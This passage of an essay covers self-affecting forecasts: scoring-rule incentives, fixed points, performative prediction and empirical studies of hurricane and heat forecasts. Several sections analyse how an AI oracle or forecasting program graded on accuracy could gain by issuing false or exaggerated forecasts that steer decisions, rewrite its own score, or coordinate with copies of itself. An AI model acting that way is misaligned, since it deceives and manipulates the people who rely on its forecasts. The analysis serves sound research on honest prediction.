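The third criterion also reveals a weakness in conditional forecasts. Conditioning on evacuation may block every path from the forecast to deaths, so that a correct conditional forecast exists. But the forecast is scored only on the condition that comes true, and it affects which condition that is. A path therefore still runs from the forecast through evacuation to the score.

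Boeken and colleagues adapt a numerical example from Othman and Sandholm, which we retell here with a mayor. The mayor can either send buses to evacuate the town, which has a 50 percent chance of preventing all deaths, or open the schools as shelters, which has a 25 percent chance. The mayor will choose the plan with the higher forecast probability of success.

If the service announces the true numbers, the mayor sends the buses, and the average Brier penalty is 0.25. If it announces 20 percent for the buses and 25 percent for the schools, the mayor opens the schools, and the average penalty is about 0.19. The service improves its score by leading the mayor to choose the worse plan. Its forecast for the schools is correct, and nobody can test its false forecast for the buses because the mayor doesn't send them.

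The average Brier penalty for a forecast f, when the true probability is p, is (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The first term measures the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when p is one half. Under both strategies, the forecast that counted had no error, so the service's whole gain came from moving the mayor to a more predictable plan.

The service can even benefit from a false forecast for the plan that the mayor carries out. Suppose the mayor opens the schools only if the service gives the buses at most 40 percent and the schools at least 40 percent. If the service announces 40 percent for both, both numbers are wrong, but its average penalty is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for honest forecasts. If the mayor chooses at random a third of the time, the false forecasts still get the lower penalty, about 0.22 compared with 0.24.

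Boeken and colleagues generalise the problem in Theorem 2, which covers any ordinary scoring rule that can give a wrong forecast of a predictable outcome a better score than a correct forecast of an unpredictable one. They prove that no such rule can guarantee honest forecasts for every way an audience might react, even if the target is forecast-invariant given the condition.

They propose two remedies that apply in narrower settings. The first, for an audience that always picks the plan that looks best under the forecast, is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the plan turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The second is to penalize the forecaster only for the error term. This requires estimating p from at least two outcomes for each plan that people actually use, and a single hurricane provides only one.

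### Where the graph can mislead

A directed path does not prove that a target is reflexive, because effects can cancel. A warning might prevent some drownings and cause some fatal crashes on crowded roads. If the two effects balanced exactly, the total number of deaths would have the same probability distribution whichever forecast the service issued. The total would be isolated, even though drownings and crashes were both reflexive. But one new road could upset the balance. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) cites a proof by Meek that almost every way of assigning probabilities to a graph produces the dependences that its paths permit.

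A coarse graph can also show a connection that a finer one would rule out. Suppose a town's wealth affects both how many residents are away on holiday before the forecast and how sturdy the houses are. The forecast affects only how many of the other residents leave. Conditioning separately on the number on holiday and the number who leave blocks the path from forecast to deaths. If the graph has a single node for everyone who is absent, the forecast and wealth both point into that node, and conditioning on it appears to open a path through wealth. Boeken and colleagues show that merging variables can have this effect in general.

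A missing arrow is more dangerous than an extra one, because each missing arrow is a claim that one thing has no direct effect on another. People drawing a graph can leave out a route because they never thought of it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* mentions a demonstration in which the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game made the game run arbitrary code. A program that played for points could in principle use such a sequence to rewrite its own score, although a natural graph of the game would have no arrow for that route.

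The arrows can also change during the event. If the storm cuts off power and phone service early, later forecasts no longer reach the residents. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams handle such changes poorly. They also note that the diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is.

### Dependence without an arrow

All three criteria assume that a forecaster can gain only from what its forecast causes. Philosophers test this assumption with Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a thousand dollars in a clear box and either a million dollars or nothing in a closed one. The closed box contains the million only if the predictor expected you to take that box alone. You may take one box or both. Your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, so *causal decision theory*, which counts only the effects of an act, recommends taking both. But people who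 take only the closed box usually get the million.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by intervening on the physical act, as the do notation does. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues for intervening on the output of the agent's decision procedure instead. The predictor foresaw your choice by modelling that procedure, so a different output would have meant a different prediction and different contents in the box.

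Copies of a forecasting program can be related in the same way. Suppose two distant counties use identical programs and face similar storms, and nobody in either county sees the other's forecast. No directed path runs from the first county's forecast to evacuation in the second, so that evacuation is isolated under the first criterion. A program that reasoned causally would also treat the evacuation as isolated. But a program that followed functional decision theory might reason that if it announces a frightening forecast, its copy will too. It could then choose its forecast partly for the sake of what happens in the other county.

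A graph can represent this reasoning if it has a node for the shared program, with arrows to both forecasts. Intervening on that node changes both counties' evacuations, while intervening on one forecast changes only that county's. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses graphs that include decision rules like this program to tell the main decision theories apart. Anyone applying the criteria to an AI predictor therefore has to decide which node the predictor treats as its choice.

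Training may not settle that question. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce oracles that reason causally, but they point out that a sufficiently capable oracle of the other kind would behave the same way on the training examples and differ only when it had something to gain. They also describe an oracle that doesn't try to influence anything but still has to predict a world containing the computer it runs on. To predict that computer's output, it may model a copy of itself, which models another copy, and so on, until it reaches a fixed point. If there are several fixed points, nobody knows in advance which one it will reach.

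Two oracles can produce a similar loop. In another example, two AI companies each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, so analyzing either one alone reveals no feedback. But each accounts for people reading the other's answer, so it must predict that answer too. The two can settle only on fixed points, the same kind of forecast that a single oracle that accounts for its own readers might have chosen.

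## Degrees between isolated and reflexive

A causal graph can show that a forecast might affect its target, but not how strongly. By definition, a death toll is reflexive whether the choice of forecast changes it by one death in a million or halves it. In practice, a forecaster can ignore the smaller effect but not the larger one.

One way to measure how strongly a forecast affects its target is the *slope*, the average change in the outcome when the forecast rises by one unit. An isolated target has a slope of zero at every forecast. Self-fulfilling effects give a positive slope, and self-defeating effects give a negative one.

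### A death toll with a slope of −0.9

Suppose that when a weather service forecasts f deaths from a hurricane, the number of people who die is

D(f) = 1000 − 0.9f

If the service forecasts no deaths, nobody leaves and 1,000 people die. If it forecasts 1,000 deaths, most people on the coast leave and 100 people die. Both forecasts are badly wrong. The forecast comes true at the fixed point, where D(f) = f, so 1.9f = 1000 and f is about 526 deaths.

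The fixed point of 526 depends on the residents as well as the storm. If they trusted the service less and the slope were −0.5, the fixed point for the same storm would be about 667. The service could also bring the toll below 526, since announcing 1,000 would save another 426 people. But its forecasts would then be wrong every time, and residents might stop listening.

### Reactions that jump

Now suppose that if the forecast is above 300 deaths, officials order an evacuation and 100 people die. Otherwise, they do nothing and 1,000 people die. As in the Covid-19 example, no single number is a correct forecast.

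Grunberg and Modigliani's proof in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), like Simon's, excludes such jumps by assuming a continuous reaction. On a chart with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting toll up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. If the toll has to be between 0 and 1,000, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so a continuous curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere. This is the simplest case of a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. In the evacuation example, the curve stays above the diagonal up to a forecast of 300 and then jumps below it without touching it.

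Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is getting the private forecast right. Their critics mostly accept the proof but dispute its assumption of continuity. Harel collects several objections. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert pointed out that in a town of ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values, so it cannot vary continuously. Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, objected that voters see and remember rounded numbers, so their reactions change in steps. Henshel observed that shops charge $39.99 because they expect sales to fall abruptly at $40.

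Rounding is a minor objection if the steps are small. If an extra point in a published poll moves the vote by half a point, rounding the poll to whole points still leaves some forecast within half a point of the result. Henshel's kind of jump is more serious, because even the closest available forecast may be far from the result. Such jumps are likely where one person or rule decides for everybody, as with an evacuation order. When thousands of residents each decide to leave at their own level of alarm, their combined reaction may change almost smoothly with the forecast.

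A fixed point may also exist without anybody being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. Harel adds that nobody can work out a creative reaction in advance, such as an engineer inventing a way to deflect an asteroid. A forecaster then can't be certain of the outcome, but could still estimate the chance that somebody will invent something. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This holds even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

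### When an accuracy score rewards steering

In the first death-toll example, a forecaster graded on squared error has no reason to leave the fixed point, where the error is zero. The forecaster still has no reason to leave it if the toll also varies by chance, as long as the forecast doesn't change how much it varies. Yes-or-no events are different because changing the chance of such an event also changes how predictable it is.

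Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p that an event will happen, and the true chance then becomes

q = 0.5 + s(p − 0.5)

where s is the slope. The only fixed point for a slope below 1 is a report of 50 percent. In this notation, the two parts of the expected Brier penalty are (p − q)² for error and q(1 − q) for unpredictability. Substituting for q, they add up to

(1 − s)²(p − 0.5)² + 0.25 − s²(p − 0.5)² = 0.25 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)²

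Moving the report away from 50 percent makes it less accurate but makes the event more predictable. If the slope s is below one half, the loss of accuracy is larger and the honest report of 50 percent scores best. If s is exactly one half, every report scores the same. If s is above one half, the forecaster does best by reporting 0 or 1. For example, when s is 0.6, reporting that the event is certain raises its chance to 80 percent and gives an expected penalty of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the honest report.

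Slopes below one half are safe in this example because its fixed point is at 50 percent, where unpredictability peaks and a small move in either direction hardly reduces it. At any other fixed point, a small move toward the nearer extreme reduces unpredictability at once, while the squared error starts from zero and grows slowly. Some exaggeration therefore improves the score at any positive slope. The table shows the best-scoring report when the fixed point is 70 percent.

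| Slope | Best-scoring report | True chance after the report | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.25% | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 72.5% | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% | 18 |

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020), which founded the field of that name, includes a biased-coin example with the same structure.

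When the slope is negative, the forecaster gains by understating the probability of the more likely outcome. Suppose the forecast is for whether a hurricane will kill more than ten people, the fixed point is again 70 percent, and the slope is −0.5 because warnings save lives. The best-scoring report is 65 percent. Fewer people leave than if the forecaster had reported 70 percent, so the chance of more than ten deaths rises to 72.5 percent, but the forecaster's expected penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.205.

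### How far from honest the best report can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem affects every scoring rule that uniquely rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence, including the Brier score. For each such rule, they construct a reaction with a slope below 1 and a single fixed point, for which a report other than the fixed point scores better. They also prove that if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at 0 or 1.

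They also show that, for a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the error in the best-scoring report is at most the steepest slope times the report's distance from 50 percent. No report is more than 50 points from the middle, so the error is at most half the slope, or five percentage points for a slope of 0.1. In simulations with straight-line reactions, the worst cases reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the errors shrank because the true chance follows the report more closely.

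For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make the error from this incentive as small as one likes, given a limit on the slope. But the rule has to make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI system trained this way might learn to forecast well only at the probabilities where the rule rewards accuracy heavily.

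With three or more outcomes, any scoring rule will leave an error at least roughly proportional to the slope for some reaction, when the slope is small. This limit applies to most practical questions, such as which of five candidates will win or how many people will die, because they have more than two possible answers. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. This is the straight-line distance across all five probabilities, so it corresponds to errors of several percentage points on individual outcomes.

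### Correcting the forecast after each round

Many forecasters use the outcome of each forecast to make the next one, without trying to work out the reaction in advance. In the first death-toll example, a service might forecast that each storm will kill as many people as the last similar one. If its first forecast were 1,000, the next four would be 100, 910, 181 and 837. The forecasts alternate above and below the fixed point of 526, each 10 percent closer to it than the last. After 44 corrections, the forecast would be within five deaths of the fixed point. With a slope steeper than −1, the swings would grow instead.

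Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove a general version of this for programs that developers repeatedly retrain on the data that their own predictions helped produce. They call a program *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged. Their measure of influence, the *sensitivity* ε, plays the part of the slope. It is the most that the distribution of the data can shift for each unit of change in the program's settings. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

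ε < γ/β

γ measures how sharply the penalty curves upward around its lowest point, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which the settings should move. For a forecast of a single number graded by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the slope lies between −1 and 1. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails.

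The condition is looser if only part of the data reacts. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the sensitivity can be twice as large if half the data comes from a source that the predictions do not affect. However, outside events can then shift the stable point between rounds, so the program has to keep adjusting to it.

A stable program may still score badly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, find a second threshold, γ/(2β), which is half the first. Below it, and under a further condition on how the data reacts, the penalty has a single minimum that a developer can search for directly. Between the two thresholds, retraining can settle on the program with the highest penalty. In the yes-or-no example with a slope of 0.6, retraining brings the report to 50 percent, where the penalty of 0.25 is higher than for any other report.

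Miller and colleagues treat this as a failure of retraining, which it is for a developer who wants only a low penalty. But 50 percent is the only honest report in that example. For that reason, Oesterheld and colleagues prefer procedures that end at fixed points, and they regard the lower penalty at 0 or 1 as an incentive to report dishonestly. The two groups use the same mathematics but disagree about whether a forecaster should get credit for making the world easier to predict.

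### Accurate forecasts that nobody would want

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) removes the assumption of continuity. He proves that a forecaster who may choose forecasts partly at random can always forecast accurately, however abruptly people react. The forecaster does not need to know how people will react, which answers Palacio-Vera's worry for cases that repeat often enough. The forecaster chooses each forecast to offset the errors of earlier ones, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed outcomes.

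"Accurate" here means *calibrated*. For example, the event happens on about 30 percent of the occasions when the forecast is about 30 percent. Perdomo's version also requires this within chosen groups of people or cases.

The evacuation example shows that a forecast can be right on average but far off for every storm. Suppose the service announces 301 deaths for seven storms in every nine, chosen at random, and 300 for the other two. Officials evacuate the coast for the first seven, and 100 people die in each. They do nothing for the other two, and 1,000 people die in each. The average toll is 300, which nearly matches the average forecast, but only because the two lower forecasts led to disasters. If the service always announced 301, it would be wrong by 201 every time, but only 100 people would die in each storm and its average squared error would be less than a third as large.

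Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly identical forecasts in nearly the same way. It does not cover the test of an auditor who checks forecasts of 300 separately from forecasts of 301, and that auditor would notice the trick immediately.

Perdomo gives a similar example with a yes-or-no event. A report of 50 percent or less makes the true chance one percentage point higher than the report, and a report above 50 percent makes it one point lower. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and just above it is calibrated but has a penalty of about 0.25, the worst available. A report of 0 or 1 has a penalty of only 0.01. He concludes that a good social predictor has to influence outcomes as well as match them. But the score doesn't determine which direction to push them. If the event is a bank failure, forecasting certain failure earns the same penalty as forecasting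 certain survival.

### When the correct forecast is the harmful one

A steep positive slope can produce several correct forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 percent, so an honest forecaster could announce any of them and be right. If the newspaper corrected its forecast after each round, a first forecast slightly below 60 percent would drift down to 10, and one slightly above would drift up to 90. The report with the best expected Brier score is 100 percent, which is not a fixed point because it makes the actual chance of a run about 95 percent.

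In *Predicting perverse donors*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that even when only one forecast is correct, it can be arbitrarily bad. A donor writes a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but, before handing it over, asks the charity to predict the gift. Whatever amount the charity names, the donor tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less. The only correct prediction is zero. If the donor instead adds £1 to the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only correct prediction is £2,000,000. The amount of the original cheque doesn't affect either result.

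The result here depends heavily on the slope being exactly 1. When the outcome is b + sf, the correct forecast is the fixed point b/(1 − s), so a change of £1 in b moves the correct forecast by £2 if the slope s is 0.5, and by £100 if it is 0.99. If the donor weighted the original £1 million at 0.1% and the charity's prediction at 99.9%, then subtracted £1, the slope would be 0.999 and the correct prediction would be £999,000.

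Armstrong accepts that real donors are rarely so suggestible, and that most self-confirming predictions concern outcomes that were already finely balanced. He worries more about forecasts that give people new ideas. In his example, the owner of a small, profitable company asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may expect disaster and close the company, which makes the answer correct. If the answer is ten times the company's value, the owner may look for a wild gamble that could earn that much and put everything into it. Armstrong also imagines a profit figure whose digits spell out an instruction. People's reactions change sharply at particular answers like these, so a slope measured among ordinary answers would not reveal them. Whether an AI predictor would find those answers depends partly on how its developers train it.

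### How small a slope is small enough

Planners can usefully compare a forecast's effect on the outcome with its usual error. Suppose a service would never forecast fewer than 200 or more than 1,000 deaths. With a slope of −0.01, its choice of forecast could change the toll by at most eight, probably far less than its usual error, so an emergency planner can treat the toll as isolated. With a slope of −0.9, the choice could change the toll by 720. A service that wants to save lives should prefer the steeper slope, but it then cannot treat the toll as determined by the storm alone.

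Someone who only wants a forecast that is still correct after publication can tolerate much more influence on the outcome. Any slope safely between −1 and 1 gives a single fixed point that repeated correction will reach. But when the slope is close to 1, the fixed point depends so much on small details of the reaction that a correct forecast offers little reassurance.

Getting honest probabilities under an accuracy score requires a smaller slope. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the error is at most half the slope, so a buyer who can accept an error of one percentage point needs a slope of no more than 0.02. With more outcomes, the limit on the error is looser, so the buyer should want an even smaller slope.

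Generally, only a slope of zero removes the incentive to steer altogether. But the incentive weakens quickly as the slope shrinks, since halving a small slope cuts the possible gain in score to about a quarter. In the 70 percent example, a slope of 0.1 lets the forecaster reduce the expected penalty by only 0.0005. A human forecaster might not bother to steer for that, but a program trained on a very large number of forecasts might still learn to. Small effects can also add up. Raising the chance of an event from 70 to 70.25 percent in a million separate cases produces about 2,500 additional events.

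All of these limits apply to the steepest slope anywhere in the range of forecasts a service might issue, and past forecasts may not reveal it. In the evacuation example, a service that had only announced tolls above 300 would measure a slope of zero, but 900 more people would die the first time it announced 299.

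## One hurricane, several targets: track, wind, damage and deaths

Hurricane Rita came ashore near the Texas-Louisiana border on September 24, 2005, less than a month after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans. Rita had first seemed headed for Corpus Christi and then for Houston. According to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?*, the storm brought 120-mile-per-hour winds and a 15-foot storm surge (seawater pushed ashore by wind) to the area around Beaumont and Port Arthur.

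No forecast could have changed where Rita went or how hard the wind blew in Beaumont, because nobody could divert or weaken the storm. The depth of water in a street is also physical, but a forecast can change it, because a city that expects a flood can put up a temporary levee. A forecast can change the damage in more ways, since owners can board up their windows and drive their cars inland. People can also leave, so the death toll depended on millions of separate decisions to stay or go.

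A forecast therefore has more ways to affect a target the more that target depends on what people do. The size of the effect in practice is hard to measure.

### Holding the storm fixed

Measuring a forecast's effect on damage requires comparing places that faced the same hazard, because strong storms get strong forecasts and also do more damage. For example, two counties might experience the same wind, which forecasters predicted correctly for the first but underestimated by 10 meters per second (22 miles per hour) for the second. If damage depends only on the storm, the two counties should on average suffer equally. If the second suffers more, the likely reason is that people there prepared less.

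Forecast errors allow this comparison because they are close to random. Forecasters use what they know about a storm, so most of the remaining error comes from things they did not know. The comparison can still be misleading if some unmeasured feature of a storm both surprises the forecasters and does extra damage.

In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, a working paper revised in February 2026, Molina and Rudik (2024) applied the test to all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. They rebuilt the official forecasts from one, two and three days before landfall. For each forecast, they took 1,000 possible tracks and wind speeds that reflected the previous five years' errors, then used a wind model to work out what each would mean for every county.

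They first asked whether counties with stronger forecast winds get more protection. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, pays for measures such as evacuations, temporary levees and generators. Compared with counties whose forecast winds were below 5 meters per second, counties with forecasts above 30 received $36 million more for such measures, while counties with forecasts of 20 to 25, a weak tropical storm, received only $4 million more. FEMA's records do not give dates, so some of this money may have paid for rescues after the storm. But if rescues made up much of the spending, it should have responded to forecast errors that became apparent only at landfall, and it did not.

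Molina and Rudik then compared damage in counties with similar actual wind and rain, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for differences between states in each storm. Damage per county was $47 million higher where forecasters had underestimated the wind by 4 to 6 meters per second than where they had been about right, and more than $220 million higher where they had underestimated it by 8 to 10. An error of 10 meters per second added damage equal to about 15 percent of a county's annual economic output. Errors of 8 to 10 occurred in only about 1.7 percent of cases. FEMA also spent $9 million more on rebuilding where the underestimate was 4 to 6 meters per second, and more than $20 million more where it was 8 to 10.

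Damage was therefore a reflexive target, since a different forecast of the same wind would have changed the cost of the damage. The effect also grows faster than the error, from roughly $9 million per meter per second of error when the error is about 5 meters per second to $24 million when it is about 9.

The calculation holds the wind fixed, so it cannot show that the wind is isolated. That conclusion still depends on the physics of storms.

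The main doubt about the damage result concerns storm surge, which the data do not measure directly. A hurricane that strengthens suddenly may surprise forecasters and also bring more water than its wind at landfall would suggest. Molina and Rudik's results held up when they allowed for wind direction and exposure to surge, which makes surge a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. The damage records are also coarse, because they give only the month. Two storms in the same month can therefore share a total, as Gustav and Ike do at $21.26 billion. The totals combine property, crops and deaths, with each death valued at $9.39 million.

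Molina and Rudik also estimate the monetary value of accuracy. Let σ be the standard deviation of the wind error, roughly its typical size, and let β be the extra cost of damage and rebuilding for each additional unit of squared error. A small reduction in σ then saves 2σβ per meter per second. In counties with hurricane-force winds, β was about $5.5 million and σ averaged 1.4 meters per second, so the saving was about $15.5 million per meter per second for each county in each storm. By this estimate, the faster progress in forecasting since 2007 has cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19 percent, or $2 billion per storm.

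The formula doesn't require data on what people spent on protection. It assumes they already choose the amount with the lowest expected total cost, so that a little more protection would cost about as much as it saved.

### Hot days and wrong forecasts

Deaths are easier to study for heat than for hurricanes, because hot days are much more common. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, matched US death records from 2005 to 2017 with the official temperature forecast from the day before. They compared days with similar actual temperatures but different forecast errors. They counted deaths over six days so that a death that a forecast hastened by only a day or two would not appear as an extra death.

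On days with a forecast average above 30°C, each degree by which the forecast was too cool added 0.073 deaths per 100,000 people. In a county of a million people, where about 22 die on an ordinary day, that is about 0.7 extra deaths. Forecasts that were too hot had no detectable effect on deaths on hot days. In freezing weather the pattern reversed, and forecasts that were too warm increased deaths. Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the errors would save 2,200 lives a year in the United States.

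They also found signs of how people respond to the forecast. When the forecast for a hot day was one degree higher, people spent 40 minutes less on leisure, a surprisingly large change for one degree, and households used 0.14 percent more electricity. The results changed little when the researchers allowed for humidity, wind, pollution and official heat warnings. When they sorted days into narrower temperature bands, however, the estimated harm from forecasts that were too cool shrank and the estimated harm from forecasts that were too hot grew. We can therefore be more confident that forecast errors cause deaths than about which errors cause them.

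Heat-wave deaths are thus reflexive, but only weakly for forecast errors of the usual size, about one degree. The effect may grow as forecasts improve. In an interview for Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), Shrader and his colleague Stephan Thies say that better forecasts could reduce US heat deaths by 18 percent by 2100, or about 25 percent if progress is faster. That estimate assumes people keep reacting as they do now. Thies points out that people who rely on a forecast because it is nearly always right could be worse off when it is wrong.

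### Deaths on the road

Heat forecasts affect the death toll mostly by helping people avoid danger. Before Hurricane Rita, however, the evacuation itself was deadly. About three million people left the Texas coast and the area inland, and traffic jams stretched for hundreds of miles in extreme heat. The Texas Tribune reports that 73 of the 139 deaths the state linked to Rita occurred before the storm reached Texas. Twenty-three people died in a bus fire and ten from the heat.

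Other sources also attribute dozens of deaths to the evacuation. *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (Baker, 2017) attributes more than 100 of at least 119 deaths to it, and Public Health Watch (2026) reports 107. The National Weather Service lists 49 heat deaths around Houston, all associated with the evacuation. The counts differ partly because the sources use different rules for which deaths to include. The Tribune's 73 deaths all came before landfall, while the Weather Service's 49 include people who died after Rita arrived.

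The forecast was only one reason so many people left. Zhang, Morss and colleagues (2007) surveyed 120 residents of the Texas coast and attributed the evacuations to uncertainty about Rita's track and strength combined with the aftermath of Katrina. Three days before landfall, Governor Rick Perry urged everyone on the coast between Beaumont and Corpus Christi to leave, and many people also left places that officials did not consider at serious risk. If forecasters had been confident by then that Rita would strike near Beaumont, probably fewer people would have left Houston and fewer would have died on the roads. No statistical comparison can confirm this, because it concerns a single storm.

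Knowing that a death toll is reflexive is therefore not enough to predict whether a forecast will raise or lower it. An alarming forecast of Rita's death toll could have come true by putting more families on the highway. It could also have saved people in Beaumont and Port Arthur who would otherwise have drowned at home, though nobody knows how many.

The Rita evacuation also casts doubt on the assumption behind Molina and Rudik's estimate of the monetary value of accurate forecasts. A family deciding whether to leave considers its own danger, but not the delay it causes for the cars behind it. Too many people can therefore evacuate even when each family's choice is sensible.

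People also react differently to forecasts from one storm to the next. When Hurricane Ike threatened Houston and Galveston in 2008, more than 1.5 million people left. Their journeys averaged six to eight hours, compared with 18 to 24 before Rita in 2005, and one assessment found that only seven of 74 deaths in Texas came before landfall. The state had improved its plans, but the roads were also emptier because tens of thousands of people refused to leave. Eric Pallares of Houston, who had spent 25 hours driving to Dallas in 2005, told the Tribune that he stayed home for Ike, and a foot of water came into his house. A forecaster who assumed the public would react to Ike as it had to Rita would have overestimated the reaction.

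### Forecasting the harm itself

People given only a wind forecast have to work out what the wind will do to them. *Impact-based forecasting* adds the likely consequences. A service that once warned only of 100 millimeters of rain might now also warn of flooded roads and late trains. Potter, Kox and colleagues explain in *Research gaps and challenges for impact-based forecasts and warnings* that forecasting agencies around the world are adopting this approach because they hope people will find the warnings more relevant and be more likely to protect themselves. The agencies are deliberately adding a reflexive target, the impacts, to an isolated one, the weather.

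Molina and Rudik measured how people react to forecasts of wind. Experiments have tested whether naming the damage makes people react more strongly, with mixed results. Most used imaginary weather. In one, people played a factory operator deciding whether to send workers to shelter from a tornado, and in another they imagined getting a thunderstorm warning while hiking in the Swiss mountains. Several such experiments found that describing the impacts made people more likely to say they would act, but another found no effect. In a further study, describing worse impacts made a difference only up to a certain point.

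Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2020), in *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, tested the idea with real storms. During the winter of 2018–19, a Swiss weather app sent its users wind warnings, and a randomly chosen group received warnings that described the likely impacts. Of about 2,600 people who gave usable survey responses, 1,426 said the warning affected their safety or their plans, and about 61 percent of those had already changed or canceled an activity. The impact descriptions made no detectable difference, but the severity of the warning and how soon the wind would arrive did. Weyrich and colleagues suggest that people facing an imminent threat act mainly on fear, which a plain warning already provokes.

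The experiment is more realistic than the imaginary scenarios, but it relied on people's reports of their own behavior, and none of the storms reached the highest warning level. Both kinds of warning included advice such as securing loose objects, which most European services leave out of standard warnings, so the plain version may have been unusually effective. The analysis of behavior covered only people who found the warning relevant, so the two groups were not strictly comparable if describing the impacts changed who found it relevant.

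The Swiss study compared two kinds of warning, not a warning with no warning, so it does not show that people ignore warnings. If the result holds more widely, a forecast of damage changes people's behavior about as much as the wind forecast it comes with.

### Checking a warning that worked

Suppose a weather service warns that a flood will strand 200 households. Officials move them out the evening before, and the flood arrives when predicted but strands nobody. The warning scores badly if its predicted harm is compared with the actual harm. Potter and colleagues cite a definition of the perfect warning as one that prevents every avoidable harm. If such a warning predicted only avoidable harms, all of those predictions would be wrong.

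Potter and colleagues collected meteorologists' answers to this problem at online workshops in 2022, for which more than 350 people from 52 countries registered. One answer is to keep checking forecasts against the weather itself. A river gauge can confirm that the flood came even if nobody was stranded. Guidelines from the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations weather agency, recommend comparing warnings statistically with observations. This works well for measurements of the weather, but it does not test whether the service correctly predicted what the flood would do to an unprepared town.

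Another answer is to estimate the losses that the warning avoided. One participant proposed comparing losses after today's warnings with losses from past events, though workshop participants acknowledged that it would be hard to credit the difference to the warning. Between 2005 and 2008, for example, Houston's evacuation plans changed, and so did its residents' memories of past storms. Molina and Rudik's method handles this problem better because it compares many counties across many storms. This also means that it can show that forecasts reduce damage on average but cannot evaluate the warning for a single flood.

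Participants also wanted better records of what people do, from surveys after the event, mobile phone movements, or an app where residents log their actions. With such records, a service could check a conditional forecast, such as the number of households a flood will strand if nobody moves them, although some precautions would still go unrecorded. Potter and colleagues suggest using causal models to estimate whether people took precautions because of the warning or would have taken them anyway.

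A further proposal was to assess how much of the damage people can prevent. A service could then compare its forecasts directly with the damage people cannot prevent, such as damage to a bridge that nobody has time to reinforce, and use estimates of avoided losses for the rest. All of these methods need data that services often lack. Agencies and insurers rarely collect damage records to check forecasts, and the public records are often incomplete or biased.

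### What the National Hurricane Center scores

The US National Hurricane Center largely avoids the problem in its annual review by grading forecasts of the storm. In the latest review, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare forecasts with the Center's later reconstruction of each storm's position, wind speed, size and formation. The average errors in position for Atlantic storms in 2025 were:

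| Time ahead | Average track error |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 32.6 nautical miles (60 km) |
| 48 hours | 53.4 nautical miles (99 km) |
| 72 hours | 85.2 nautical miles (158 km) |
| 120 hours | 162.0 nautical miles (300 km) |

Errors in hurricane track forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75 percent over the past couple of decades. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that track errors in 2025 were smaller than the average for the previous five years, but larger than in 2024, when the National Hurricane Center set accuracy records at every forecast time. An AI model from Google DeepMind was slightly more accurate than the official track forecasts up to three days ahead. Wind speed was harder to predict in 2025 because an unusually large share of forecasts involved storms that strengthened rapidly. The average wind speed error two days ahead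 was 13.7 knots, above the official goal of 10.

The Center also has a goal for the error in its two-day track forecasts, which was 52 nautical miles in 2025. It narrowly missed it, with an error of 53.4. Its track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings are in effect, but the warnings do not change the storms' paths. Cangialosi and colleagues think this is because forecasters have more observations, including aircraft measurements, of storms that threaten the coast.

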